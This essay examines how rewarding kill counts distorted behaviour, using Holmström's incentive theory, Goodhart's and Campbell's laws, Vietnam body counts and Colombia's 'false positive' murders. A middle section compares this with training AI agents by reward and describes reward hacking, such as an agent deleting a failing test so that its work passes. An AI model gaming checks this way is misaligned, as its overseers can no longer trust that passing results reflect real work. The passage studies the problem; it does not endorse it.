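# What institutional experience with kill-count metrics shows about rewarding agents for outcomes

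## What is a kill-count metric, and why do institutions reward it?

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched the Army of Drones Bonus programme in 2025. Drone units upload video of their strikes to a military data system and receive points for each verified strike. They spend the points on drones and other equipment in a government online shop. A destroyed tank earns more points than a dead soldier, and a soldier taken alive now earns more than one killed (Al-Majdalani, 2026, *Gamified War in Ukraine*).

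The programme is a recent example of an old practice. Armies and police forces have often judged their people by how many enemies they killed, suspects they arrested or targets they struck, and have tied promotion, leave, money or equipment to the number. US forces in Vietnam and the Colombian army in its war against guerrillas used body counts, and police departments have used arrests. A kill-count metric is a tally of enemies reported killed that an institution uses to judge or reward those who report it. A historian's estimate of war dead is not a kill-count metric, because it does not decide the promotion of the officers who supplied the figures.

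In economics, the principal is the party that sets the goal and the reward, such as a ministry or a general staff. The agent is the party that acts for the principal, such as a battalion, an officer, a drone crew or a computer program. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the principal's goal.

Incentive strength is how much an agent's reward changes when the measured result changes. In the simplest scheme, the reward is w + bx, where w is a fixed amount, x is the measured result and b is the incentive strength. On 4 December 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry raised the incentive strength for hitting jet-powered drones. Short-range air defence units will earn five times as many points for a verified hit on a Geran-4 or Geran-5 as for one on a piston-engined drone of the Shahed type (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).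 A quota is a number of results that an agent must reach within a period, and it concentrates the incentive just below that number. One more arrest is worth a great deal to a police officer who is one short on the last day of the month, but it may be worth nothing to a colleague who has already met the quota.

### Why institutions count

A commander cannot watch most of what a patrol does. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture in economics, sets out the standard model of this problem. The agent chooses an effort e, but the principal sees only a result x = e + ε, where ε is luck and measurement error. A patrol that met no one may have avoided the enemy, or may have searched an empty valley all night.

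The principal can then reward only x, and the best scheme in the model uses each result as evidence of whether the agent worked hard. It compares the probability of that result if the agent worked hard with its probability if the agent did not. The agent gets a bonus if the ratio of the first probability to the second is above one and a penalty if it is below one. The adjustment is larger the further the ratio is from one.

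A result that depends mostly on luck should therefore carry little reward. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a background text on the prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, applies this to managers in risky industries, who should receive relatively more of their pay as a fixed salary. Contact with a guerrilla force depends heavily on chance and on what the guerrillas do, so by the same reasoning armies should tie rewards only weakly to kills, though they have often tied them strongly.

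Institutions reward kill counts partly because officers are evaluated long before security or victory arrives, if it arrives at all. US Army officers in Vietnam generally held a field command for six or twelve months, notes Askonas (2017) in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, while rural construction and popular support for a government take far longer to build. The number of enemy dead was the one figure such an officer could reliably change before superiors wrote the evaluation. In a conventional war, the position of the front line gives a rough measure of progress in the meantime. Unconventional wars have no front line to measure progress by, as the historian Gregory Daddis pointed out in an email interview published by OUPblog. An army fighting one therefore looks for another measure.

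Numerical totals from two districts are also easier to compare than reports on village morale. Al-Majdalani writes that Ukrainian units compare their point tallies and appear on informal leader boards that circulate on social media. Holmström's model partly justifies such comparisons, because if two agents face the same outside conditions, comparing their results filters out the luck they share. But two battalions in different provinces share little of that luck, and Holmström warns that comparing agents who work together harms cooperation or leads to collusion.

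A kill count may also serve purposes other than measuring success. In Ukraine, the uploaded videos give headquarters an archive of battlefield data, and the points let small units order equipment faster than a central bureaucracy would supply it. A principal can therefore have good reasons to keep a count even when it is a doubtful measure of success.

### A death as a proxy

In Holmström's basic model, the result x is both what the principal measures and what the principal wants, since the principal keeps x minus the agent's pay. That assumption fails for kill counts. A government at war wants safety or a settlement on acceptable terms, and a reported kill contributes to either only if someone died, that person was a fighter, the enemy cannot or will not replace the loss, and the resulting weakness has some practical effect. The report is evidence for the first two conditions at most.

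So the metric can fail in two ways. The count may be false because nobody died, two units claimed the same body, or the body was a civilian's. Even an accurate count may be irrelevant if the enemy recruits replacements. Critics have made both charges against the body count. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reports that nearly two-thirds of the American generals who answered a survey by Kinnard, a general turned professor, called it "often inflated". Askonas thinks the totals at headquarters were reasonably accurate but argues that the US military vastly underestimated the losses its enemy would accept.

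Verification, in which someone other than the claimant checks a claimed result, can correct a false count but not a true count of the wrong thing. A reviewer who watches a strike video can confirm that a drone hit a man in a trench, and can perhaps rule out a second claim for the same man, but will not learn from the video whether the trench mattered. Al-Majdalani asks of the Ukrainian programme whether destroyed equipment counts as success in itself or only when it advances an operation.

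### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Attaching a reward to a count tends to make both failures worse. The best-known statement of this comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set money supply targets to control inflation, and each bank chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, he remarked that a regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first to mention Goodhart's law.

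Goodhart describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The observation also has a statistical explanation. A central bank that picks the steadiest of several series is choosing partly on luck, so that series will tend to become less steady afterwards. Goodhart's own explanation is that people who are given a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it. He adds, in a point that applies directly to armies, that the authority that set the target also wants to show success and may tolerate manipulation it notices.

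The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*. It is too absolute for most purposes. A measure that becomes a target tends to become less useful, and how much less depends on how strong the incentive is and how easily people can change the number without getting closer to the goal.

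Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, had proposed versions of a similar idea since 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more an institution relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. A Soviet nail factory did best by making its largest nails when planners judged output by weight, and its smallest when they judged it by number. In a school experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. As a result, the marks no longer showed what the pupils knew, even though nobody needed to falsify them.

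Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal. His most suggestive comparison came from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He argued that this was because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, and the census had not. Public trust is only a rough guide to honesty, but if Campbell was right, the honesty of a count can depend more on its consequences than on its safeguards.

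*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), the management scholar Steven Kerr's update of his 1975 paper, collects examples of systems that reward behaviour the rewarder hopes to discourage. One example compares American soldiers in two wars, though it concerns tours of duty rather than body counts. A soldier in the Second World War went home when the war was won, so obeying an order to take a hill served his own wish to leave. A soldier in Vietnam went home when his tour ended, whether or not the war was won, and if he refused orders he was more likely to be sent to rest than punished. Kerr concedes some oversimplification. The argument also overlooks that one soldier's obedience hardly changes the date of victory, so each man in 1944 had reason to leave the hill to the others.

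Two of the causes Kerr lists apply closely to kill counts. Managers are drawn to simple, "objective" standards, which can work when a task is highly predictable but otherwise tend to replace the goal. Managers also over-reward what is easy to see, as basketball scouts do when they notice shooters more than passers.

Another of Kerr's cases comes closer to paying for kills, because the person who makes the judgement earns more for one answer. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists received $325 for an examination if they found an elderly or disabled person incompetent, and $125 if they found the person competent. Of 598 proceedings completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr doesn't compare Broward with a county that paid a flat fee, and most people who reach such a hearing may well be incapacitated, so the figures don't show that the fee changed the verdicts.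 But the fee did make a false alarm more profitable than a correct negative. A false alarm is an innocent or harmless case that someone mistakenly treats as hostile, which here means a competent person whom the court declares incompetent.

Holmström finds that Kerr's article offers few alternatives. Later theory offers one. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that weak incentives overall, or a fixed salary, may serve the principal better when a job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them. A strong reward for the measurable part draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay follows test scores may neglect creativity and independent thinking.

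### Training an AI agent by reward

The agent in such an arrangement can also be an AI agent, a program that takes a series of actions to complete a task. It is usually built on a large neural network, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the agent attempts a task many times, and a test or a grader gives an attempt a score, called the reward signal. The training procedure slightly alters the adjustable numbers to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Suppose an agent tries eight times to repair faulty software and three of the repairs pass the tests. Training makes what the agent did in those three attempts more likely, including any steps that contributed nothing, and the procedure repeats this over a great many tasks. A soldier hears of a bonus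 and decides how to respond, but training changes the AI agent's dispositions directly, even if nobody tells the agent about the reward.

In the software example, the reward depends only on the outcome. Designers can instead have a grader score each step of the work, whatever the final result. An army faces the same choice when it decides whether to reward a soldier for the kill or for identifying the target correctly before firing. Outcome rewards are easy to apply wherever a reliable test exists, and they leave the agent free to find a method its designers did not know. But they don't depend on the method used, so an agent that deletes the failing test can score as well as one that repairs the fault. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that an AI agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Rewards for steps can penalise the deletion, but they require a grader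 that recognises a good step, and the grader's score is itself a proxy.

### What makes a domain adversarial

An adversarial domain is one in which an opponent adapts to defeat or deceive the agent. War and policing are adversarial because enemies and suspects change what they do, whereas the steel in a nail factory doesn't react to the factory's target. Chess is adversarial too, but its rules settle who has won, and neither player can fake a checkmate. In war and policing, the opponent can also affect the measurement. A decoy tank draws a strike that looks like a success on video, and a fighter without a uniform makes any count of fighters uncertain.

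In Holmström's model, ε is ordinarily noise that the agent's conduct does not affect. In an adversarial domain, part of ε is decided by an opponent who has been watching the agent. Askonas points out that the North Vietnamese controlled much of their losses by choosing when not to fight. A low count could therefore mean that an American battalion had been idle or that the enemy had declined battle, and no one could tell which from the count alone. The principal has to keep revising the measure as the opponent adapts. Russia now flies jet-powered attack drones as well as piston-engined ones, and the fivefold points that Laichter reported are one such revision.

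## What did the body count do to the American war in Vietnam?

In February 1966, President Lyndon Johnson met in Honolulu with General William Westmoreland, who led the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. Westmoreland left with a written list of goals for the year. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) reports that he was to raise the population living in secure areas by ten percent, open twenty percent more of the critical roads and railways, and increase the destruction of enemy bases by thirty percent. He was also to "attrite" the enemy by the end of the year "at a rate as high as their capability to put men in the field". Westmoreland gave this last goal the highest priority, and he needed a count of the dead to tell whether he had reached it.

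### Attrition and the crossover point

Attrition means killing or capturing enemy soldiers until the enemy can no longer replace them. American planners used the term "crossover point" for the moment when enemy losses began to exceed replacements. Beyond it the enemy's forces would shrink, and the enemy might give up once it saw that it could not win. *The War in Numbers* (Moïse, 2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, links MACV's reliance on attrition to Washington never allowing the US military to invade Laos or North Vietnam on a large scale. The military instead tried to wear down the communist forces inside South Vietnam.

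Those forces were of two kinds. Westmoreland compared the North Vietnamese regulars and the large units of the Viet Cong, the southern insurgents, to "bully boys" waiting with crowbars to tear down a house. He called the village guerrillas and political organisers "termites" eating at its foundations. American troops would keep the regulars and large units away while the South Vietnamese army dealt with the guerrillas and organisers. Protecting the villages and winning them over, which the Americans called pacification, would therefore come second. In this plan, the body count was a means of making the population secure.

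The body count soon overshadowed the other Honolulu goals. MACV went on computing figures for roads, hamlets and aid, and Askonas counts more than 180 measures, but only the body count could show how near the crossover point was. The focus on killing drew early objections. A study for the Army's chief of staff concluded in March 1966 that the war had to be won in the villages, but MACV recommended downgrading the study to a "conceptual document". General Victor Krulak of the Marines wrote to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, that the number of Viet Cong killed could be "a dubious index of success". He argued that the killing might do more harm than good if it also devastated friendly areas.

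### From the patrol to Saigon

MACV's 1966 rules allowed a unit to report a confirmed kill for every male of fighting age who died in a fight, and for anyone else killed who was known to have carried arms. The rules barred reports of probable kills, but they could still count civilians as enemy dead, because a 25-year-old farmer was a male of fighting age whether or not he had ever held a rifle. The Marine lieutenant Philip Caputo recalled a looser rule of thumb in the field: "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC."

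Soldiers rarely marked the corpses, so a second unit crossing the same ground could count them again. The enemy often carried off its dead. Daddis writes that superiors might accept a canteen in place of a body where shells had left too little to count.

Units then radioed the number up the chain of command, often because a superior was asking for it. One officer recalled being asked "What is the body count?" before anyone asked whether he needed ammunition. H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led the US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, said that callers told him to make up a number if he did not have one. He would give a figure such as 250 to stop them from asking.

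Officials in Saigon sometimes announced enemy casualties before troops in the field had counted them. When a nine-day siege of the Special Forces camp at Pleiku ended in late 1965, MACV's chief of staff asked for a body count for a briefing. The camp's commander, Major Charles Beckwith, answered that his men had not yet gone outside the camp's perimeter. By the time he reported forty enemy casualties, Saigon had announced a figure five times as large.

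The same reports included estimates from the air. After a battle at Lo Khe in March 1966, the 1st Infantry Division claimed 199 Viet Cong killed and estimated another 300 from aerial observation. MACV largely accepted such estimates at face value, and staff officers made few inquiries to distinguish them from counted bodies.

MACV then assumed that for every 100 reported dead, another 28 enemy soldiers had wounds that would kill or permanently disable them. By 1967 it had raised the 28 to 35. The allowance was reasonable in principle, since wounded soldiers do die out of sight. But MACV also applied it to false reports, so by 1967 a false claim of 100 dead added 135 to the enemy's recorded losses.

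### What a body was worth

Low counts hurt an officer's chances of promotion, according to Moïse. A member of one general's staff believed that superiors judged all tactical commanders partly by how many of the enemy they killed. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts that Kinnard, who later surveyed his fellow generals about the war, overheard a colonel telling a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general answered, "Well, brigade commanders aren't," implying that the colonel could be replaced.

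The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, a group of civilian analysts under McNamara, observed that "padded claims kept everyone happy" and that nobody suffered for overstating enemy losses. An officer who reported too few enemy dead might have to explain why so many Americans had died for so little. McNamara added to the pressure on a visit in October 1966, when he expressed displeasure that one division's body count was low compared with another's.

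Some units turned the count into a contest. The 25th Infantry Division ran a "Best of the Pack" competition among its platoons, with these points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each "possible body count" | +10 |
| Each enemy crew-served weapon captured, such as a heavy machine gun | +100 |
| Each tactical radio captured | +200 |
| Each American soldier killed | −500 |

A platoon that lost one man needed fifty bodies to bring its score back to zero. Bodies were also the easiest item to invent, because a platoon had to hand over a captured radio but only had to report a possible body. The penalty for American deaths presumably encouraged caution, but it also gave platoons a reason to shell a tree line from a distance, which kept them safer and made it harder to tell who had been in the trees.

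Soldiers had reasons besides the formal rewards to want a high count. Some compared a confirmed kill to scoring a touchdown, and a unit that had marched for days without seeing anyone was glad to have something to show for it. Others wanted revenge for dead friends. So it is hard to say how much of the killing or the false reporting the formal rewards caused. Commanders also differed in how much they cared about the count. According to HistoryNet, General Frederick Weyand, who once commanded the 25th Division, said that he did not know its body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot".

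The body count could influence an officer even when nobody pressed him about it. Colonel Donald Siebert commanded a brigade of the 9th Infantry Division under a general who, he recalled, placed no undue emphasis on body counts. When his brigade's numbers stayed low, Siebert still reviewed his operations, asking whether his men were too cautious or his intelligence was poor. He concluded that his men were doing their job of providing local security and that the enemy was avoiding them. A less confident colonel might have sent his battalions elsewhere to look for a fight.

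Arthur Collins, who commanded the 4th Infantry Division, wrote in 1966 that the objective in a limited war was to neutralise the enemy's political and military influence among the people. Yet he still judged his officers by a proxy for that goal, the body count. He told his principal subordinates that a unit that fought without getting a body count was, as a rule, "not pushing in the way it should".

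Other counts had similar effects. In 1964 American advisers to the South Vietnamese navy began rating coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. Crews could raise that number without lying by searching waters crowded with fishing boats. According to a Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols, crews did this and spent less time where they were more likely to find the Viet Cong.

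### What the generals said

Kinnard knew the reporting firsthand because he had been chief of operations analysis in MACV's operations directorate in 1966 and 1967. In 1974, four years after he left the Army, he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. *Post-War Truth Telling*, Frank Jones's review of Kinnard's book *The War Managers*, gives the response rate as 64 percent, or about 111 generals.

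Of the generals who replied, 61 percent said that the body count was "often inflated". On a separate item, 55 percent called the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with American ones, a "misleading device to estimate progress". Some accounts say the generals called the body count "grossly exaggerated". Kinnard used that phrase when he described the same 61 percent to the *Washington Post*, but the answer in the book is "often inflated", and units can inflate a figure often without inflating it by much.

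Sixty-one percent of the 111 generals who replied is about 68, or four in ten of those Kinnard wrote to. Those who did not reply may have had a higher opinion of the count. But the generals who did reply had run the war, many had passed the figures up the chain of command, and they had little to gain by disowning them. Their written comments were often harsher than their multiple-choice answers. One general called the count "a fake – totally worthless". Another, whom History News Network quotes, wrote that many commanders had filed false reports "to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command.

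### How large was the error?

Daddis reports that the Systems Analysis office estimated that the number of enemy killed was 29 percent below MACV's count for 1966 and 34 percent below it for 1967. The analysts could not tell how much of the gap came from double-counting, dishonest reports or civilians counted as enemy dead.

Askonas thinks the American figures were off by no more than 15 or 20 percent, judging by what historians now know about North Vietnamese losses. He argues that the largest share of the counted dead came from artillery and bombing rather than from infantry patrols, whose reports were the easiest to inflate. He considers the artillery and bombing assessments more controlled and conservative. Daddis's evidence casts some doubt on this. One officer he cites struggled to supervise a count after an artillery strike had scattered limbs over a wide area. A cavalry commander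 said he estimated the casualties he could not count "by guess and by golly".

Moïse accepts that officers exaggerated wildly, but doubts that the total was far too high. He argues that fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died were in places where the Americans or their allies could have seen the bodies. Shelling and air strikes killed people in places that nobody inspected, and disease must have killed many more. These uncounted deaths roughly balanced the false claims, or perhaps outweighed them. The United States claimed that hostile action had killed 851,000 communist soldiers between 1965 and 1972. After the war the Vietnamese government reported 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing on its side, over a longer period and from all causes. Moïse sees no obvious inconsistency between the two figures, but he notes that the Vietnamese numbers are so round that they are probably rough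 estimates.

These positions can be reconciled. Suppose MACV reports 100 enemy dead, of whom 66 are enemy soldiers, and another 34 enemy soldiers die uncounted. About a third of the reported deaths are then false, as the analysts' figure for 1967 would suggest, but the total of 100 is correct.

If false claims and uncounted deaths happened to cancel out nationally, the count might be good enough for judging the crossover point, which depends only on total losses. It would still not help anyone compare two battalions. Superiors rewarded officers for their units' counts, and the numbers were least reliable at that level. False claims rise with the pressure on officers, while uncounted deaths depend on where shells fall and who gets malaria, so the two need not cancel out within a unit. A battalion could double its count by lying while the national total stayed roughly correct.

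### Operation Speedy Express

The most notorious case is Operation Speedy Express, which the 9th Infantry Division conducted in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969 under Major General Julian Ewell, who was enthusiastic about body counts. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen reported dead.

A body without a weapon is not necessarily a civilian's. Survivors pick up rifles or lose them in canals, and a helicopter crew that fires on a group of men cannot land to search them. Some guerrillas and porters carried no weapon. Still, the gap between bodies and weapons is very large for a force that claimed to have been fighting armed units. In 1972 the Army's inspector general estimated that the operation caused between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. If all of them had died and been counted as enemy soldiers, they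 would make up roughly half to two-thirds of the body count. The true share was probably lower, since some will have survived and others will never have been counted.

Ewell defended the division's methods in a book he wrote with Ira Hunt, which the Army published in 1974. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) quotes the core of their argument, which was that the emphasis on aid projects was a mistake and only "brute force" could overcome Viet Cong control. Ewell and Hunt also wrote that battalion commanders had authority to use heavy firepower in populated areas. Their argument that firepower worked does not establish who the dead were. The officials in charge of pacification were furious, and Askonas writes that the operation undid years of their work. Creighton Abrams, who had succeeded Westmoreland, later gave Ewell a higher command, from which other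 officers could infer what the Army valued.

It is harder to establish how far the count itself led soldiers to kill civilians. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether it encouraged troops to raise their totals by breaking the rules of engagement, which set out when they may open fire. The resulting internal report found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. Of the generals Kinnard surveyed, only 19 percent said that the whole chain of command had followed the rules carefully before the My Lai massacre became public in November 1969, and 15 percent said that commanders had not particularly considered them in the day-to-day conduct of the war. Neither source compares units under strong pressure for a high body count with units under little, so the accusation remains plausible but untested.

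### Would an accurate count have helped?

Even with a perfect count of the dead, MACV could not have known whether the enemy was shrinking without also knowing how many soldiers the enemy had and how many it was adding. Moïse shows that these figures were worse than the body count. MACV's January 1966 estimate included 39,175 "political" personnel, and that number stayed exactly the same until October 1967. In May 1967 the command's intelligence chief was ready to roughly double it and to raise the figures for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked the change.

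In October MACV dropped the political personnel and the militias from its published estimate of enemy strength, which fell from 295,840 to 235,852. At the end of January 1968, as the communists launched the Tet Offensive, MACV's intelligence staff listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July the staff admitted that the January figure had been 93,501. The same wish for good news that had raised the enemy's reported losses had also lowered its reported strength.

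A more basic obstacle was the enemy's control over its own losses. According to an Army operational report, the enemy had started 88 percent of the fighting against US forces, nearly half of it by ambush. The Americans could use more firepower to kill more men in each fight, but the enemy largely decided how many fights there were. If its losses came close to what it could replace, it could fight less often until it had recovered, which would keep the Americans from reaching the crossover point.

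In a war like this, an accurate count would mostly have measured how often the enemy was willing to fight. It might have exposed the failure sooner, but the main evidence of failure was already visible. In its evaluation for March 1966, MACV reported a 17 percent rise in Viet Cong killed but conceded that the enemy's strength was "largely undiminished". Three months later Charles Mohr of the *New York Times* wrote that, statistically, "the war has been won several times already", but he thought it mattered more that 200,000 enemy troops were still fighting.

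In 1968, however, the enemy chose to fight on a large scale. For 21 weeks from late January, combat killed an average of 403 Americans a week, and the communist side suffered far heavier losses, which seriously weakened it. The best sign of how this affected the war in the villages comes from a rival measure of progress that MACV had begun using in 1967.

### The Hamlet Evaluation System

From 1967, the Hamlet Evaluation System graded South Vietnam's hamlets by how much control the government had over them. A hamlets were almost free of the Viet Cong and had working services such as schools and health care. B and C hamlets were reasonably secure. The Viet Cong had a significant presence at night in D hamlets, dominated E hamlets at night, and fully controlled hamlets in the last category, VC.

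In January 1968, about 45 percent of graded hamlets were in categories A to C. The share fell to about 40 percent that May, then rose to 81 percent by January 1970. Enemy losses therefore had some bearing on control of the countryside, but other things had changed too, including a policy of spreading government control quickly and thinly over as many hamlets as possible. Fewer than 4 percent of hamlets had earned an A by 1970.

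The grades were biased too, because the American and Vietnamese officers who could influence them often benefited in their careers when an area seemed to be improving. A hamlet under complete Viet Cong control might also be missing from the government's lists, so nobody counted it as lost. Moïse nevertheless considers the grades more realistic than either the body count or MACV's estimates of enemy strength.

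After two studies in 1968 showed that the advisers' subjective grades did not always match conditions on the ground, the United States hired a consulting firm to build a more objective version of the grading system. American advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, and a computer grouped most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, the computer started with the five grades from A to E as equally likely and revised the probabilities with each answer. It then calculated an expected score, counting an A as five points and an E as one, and rounded it to the nearest grade, so 4.4999 points became a B and 4.5001 became an A. Fixed rules combined the 19 rounded scores into the single grade that military planners saw.

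### What the firepower did

Planners used that grade, among other things, to allocate air strikes, which let Dell and Querubin measure what bombing did to a village. The Americans tended to bomb places where the insurgency was already growing, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed villages would mislead. Dell and Querubin could instead compare hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold. Two such hamlets were almost identical, but the one just below the threshold was significantly more likely to be bombed.

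The estimate divides the jump in an outcome at the threshold, such as the presence of a guerrilla squad, by the jump in bombing. This method works only if nothing else changes at the threshold. Dell and Querubin found that hamlets on the two sides had been similar beforehand, and they found no sign that commanders systematically used the score to send ground or naval forces. They also found that the thresholds made no difference during a trial period in 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but planners did not receive them.

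The table gives the estimated effect of moving from no bombing to the average level in the sample.

| Outcome | Change in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political branch is active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Children have access to primary school | −16 |
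| People take part in non-communist civic organisations | −13 |

The first effect is very large, given that 38 percent of the sample had a guerrilla squad. Bombing also worsened security, which lowered the hamlet's score in the next quarter and made further bombing more likely. Dell and Querubin found little sign that the insurgents had moved in from neighbouring villages, and local guerrilla squads were made up of local people anyway.

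The results apply only to hamlets that the Americans bombed because of a marginally lower grade. They do not cover strikes on important targets about which planners had detailed intelligence, because planners would have bombed those on either side of the threshold. Within that limit, the study is strong evidence for Krulak's warning that killing Viet Cong could do more harm than good. If an air strike kills ten guerrillas and the village then raises a new squad, the strike adds to L in the short run and to R later, but the body count recorded only the addition to L.

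Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets near the boundary between two military regions. The Marines commanded the northern region, where they placed small units in villages, worked with local militias and ran development projects. In the region to the south, the Army relied on firepower and search-and-destroy raids. The public services that the Marines targeted were better in hamlets just inside the Marine region. The Viet Cong were less likely to be present in these hamlets and attacked them less, and residents viewed the United States and every level of the South Vietnamese government more favourably. The two sides of the boundary had been broadly alike in geography, urbanisation and earlier Viet Cong attacks, and the two services' troops had similar scores on the armed forces' entrance test.

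The comparison between the Army and the Marines does not isolate the effect of the body count. The two services did measure success differently. The Army favoured the body count, the kill ratio, the number of days battalions spent on operations and the ammunition they fired, while the Marines tracked the work they put into pacification. But doctrine, tactics and measures all changed together at the boundary, and Dell and Querubin cannot separate their effects or rule out other differences between the services. The bombing study does not isolate the body count either, because hamlet grades guided the bombing. The Army preferred heavy firepower long before Vietnam, and might have fought in much the same way if nobody had counted the dead. Isolating the effect of the count would require comparing commanders with the same doctrine and weapons, only some of whom were rewarded for kills.

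## How did rewards for combat kills lead Colombian soldiers to murder civilians?

Colombia comes closer than Vietnam to such a comparison. From 2002 to 2008 its army rewarded combat kills with leave, medals, promotion and money, and some commanders had much more to gain from these rewards than others. During those years soldiers across the country murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these murders false positives, a euphemism that the magazine *Cambio* introduced in 2007.

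The inflated counts in Vietnam came mostly from invented bodies, double counts and civilians who had died in the fighting. Colombian soldiers instead typically picked people they knew were not guerrillas and killed them to have deaths to report.

### What a combat kill was worth

Álvaro Uribe won the presidency in 2002, after failed peace talks had disillusioned many voters. Colombia's two largest guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN, were still fighting the state. Uribe's government spent heavily on the armed forces, which had about 160,000 soldiers when he took office and nearly tripled by the end of the decade. The government also gave soldiers stronger incentives to fight. Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020) find in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* that informal rewards for kills increased soon after Uribe took office, about three years before the best-known written rules.

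Rewards for combat kills included vacation time, medals, promotions, training courses and congratulations from superiors, according to a 2015 Human Rights Watch report. One soldier told Philip Alston, who investigated the killings of civilians for the United Nations, that his unit got 15 days of leave for a kill. Soldiers tried to earn the leave when important holidays approached. Another soldier described a sergeant who won a trip to the United States for a human rights course and took part in more such killings after he returned.

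The most important written rule was Directive 29, a secret army document of 17 November 2005 that the press later obtained. It set payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups, seizing weapons and passing on information. Acemoglu and colleagues single out four of its features:

- The payments were in principle for outside informants, but the directive did not explicitly exclude soldiers, and some soldiers received them.
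- The directive allowed no more than 15 rewards for the top leaders of armed groups, but it set no limit on rewards for lower commanders and foot soldiers.
- An operation could earn a reward even if no superior officer had authorised it beforehand.
- Intelligence that appeared only after a killing could justify the killing.

These rules made it profitable to kill ordinary civilians. A farm worker could not pass for a famous guerrilla leader, but he could pass for a foot soldier, and the directive allowed payment for any number of foot soldiers. His killers could also assemble the evidence against him after killing him.

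A presidential decree of May 2006 offered larger payments, up to twelve months' salary, to members of the armed forces and the intelligence service who took part in successful operations of "national importance". Only very senior people could receive these bonuses, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not hold them directly responsible for the murders. Uribe revoked the decree a year later.

Commanders' demands probably mattered more than the written rules. Directive 29 paid for captures as well as kills, but some commanders wanted only kills. One soldier said that General Torres Escalante, then a colonel commanding Brigade XVI, told his men "you talk to me about killings" and approved rewards from confidential funds for killing civilians. A colonel named Borja, who led a special unit in Brigade XI, confessed to 57 false positives. He said the colonel commanding the brigade wanted it to rank first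 in the army for rebels killed, set kill targets and advised subordinates on how to claim rewards for murdered civilians. Those who missed their quota lost their posts or had to move elsewhere.

### How soldiers staged a killing

In June 2026 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a tribunal Colombia created after its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC, sentenced retired lieutenant colonel Germán León Durán. His infantry battalion, part of Brigade XVI, had murdered 31 people between December 2005 and November 2006. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP condena al coronel retirado Germán León Durán por «falsos positivos»* (2026) gives enough detail to follow a killing from beginning to end.

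Recruiters, some of them minors, offered work to poor young men in other parts of the country and brought them to the battalion's area. The battalion also chose local people and invented criminal records or links to armed groups for them. León Durán then signed an operations order, which released the battalion's logistics and authorised his men to act. The soldiers killed the victim, reported a death in combat and often hid the body so the family would not find it.

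Soldiers also needed a weapon to leave with the body. A soldier who witnessed as many as 25 such cases in 2007 and 2008 said that units set aside captured weapons without recording them or bought weapons illegally. Directive 29 allowed a separate reward for a weapon, so soldiers could claim two rewards for one murder.

The staging was sometimes careless. Acemoglu and colleagues describe photographs that the magazine *Semana* published in 2010, showing one victim with his right boot on his left foot and another with a gun's magazine inside his boot. Soldiers had placed one man's fingers on the trigger of a weapon that had not been fired, according to forensic tests. They had also put grenades in a victim's pockets, though a real fighter who carried them there would have risked blowing himself up.

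Soldiers could get away with such mistakes because few people looked closely. Alston cited estimates that as many as 98.5 percent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. León Durán told the court that he had deliberately skipped the verification he was supposed to do, so as not to compromise himself, and that he had put his military career before being a decent person.

The civilian attorney general's office was responsible for the initial investigation of combat deaths, so a unit that invented a death would have had no body to show. A body proves that someone died, but not who it was. The need to produce one may therefore have led some soldiers to murder civilians when they would otherwise have only filed a false report.

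According to the JEP, 94.8 percent of the results the battalion reported under León Durán were illegitimate. The battalion also became known as the unit with the most kills in its brigade, so a general who judged battalions by kill count would have rated it the best.

### A model of good and bad effort

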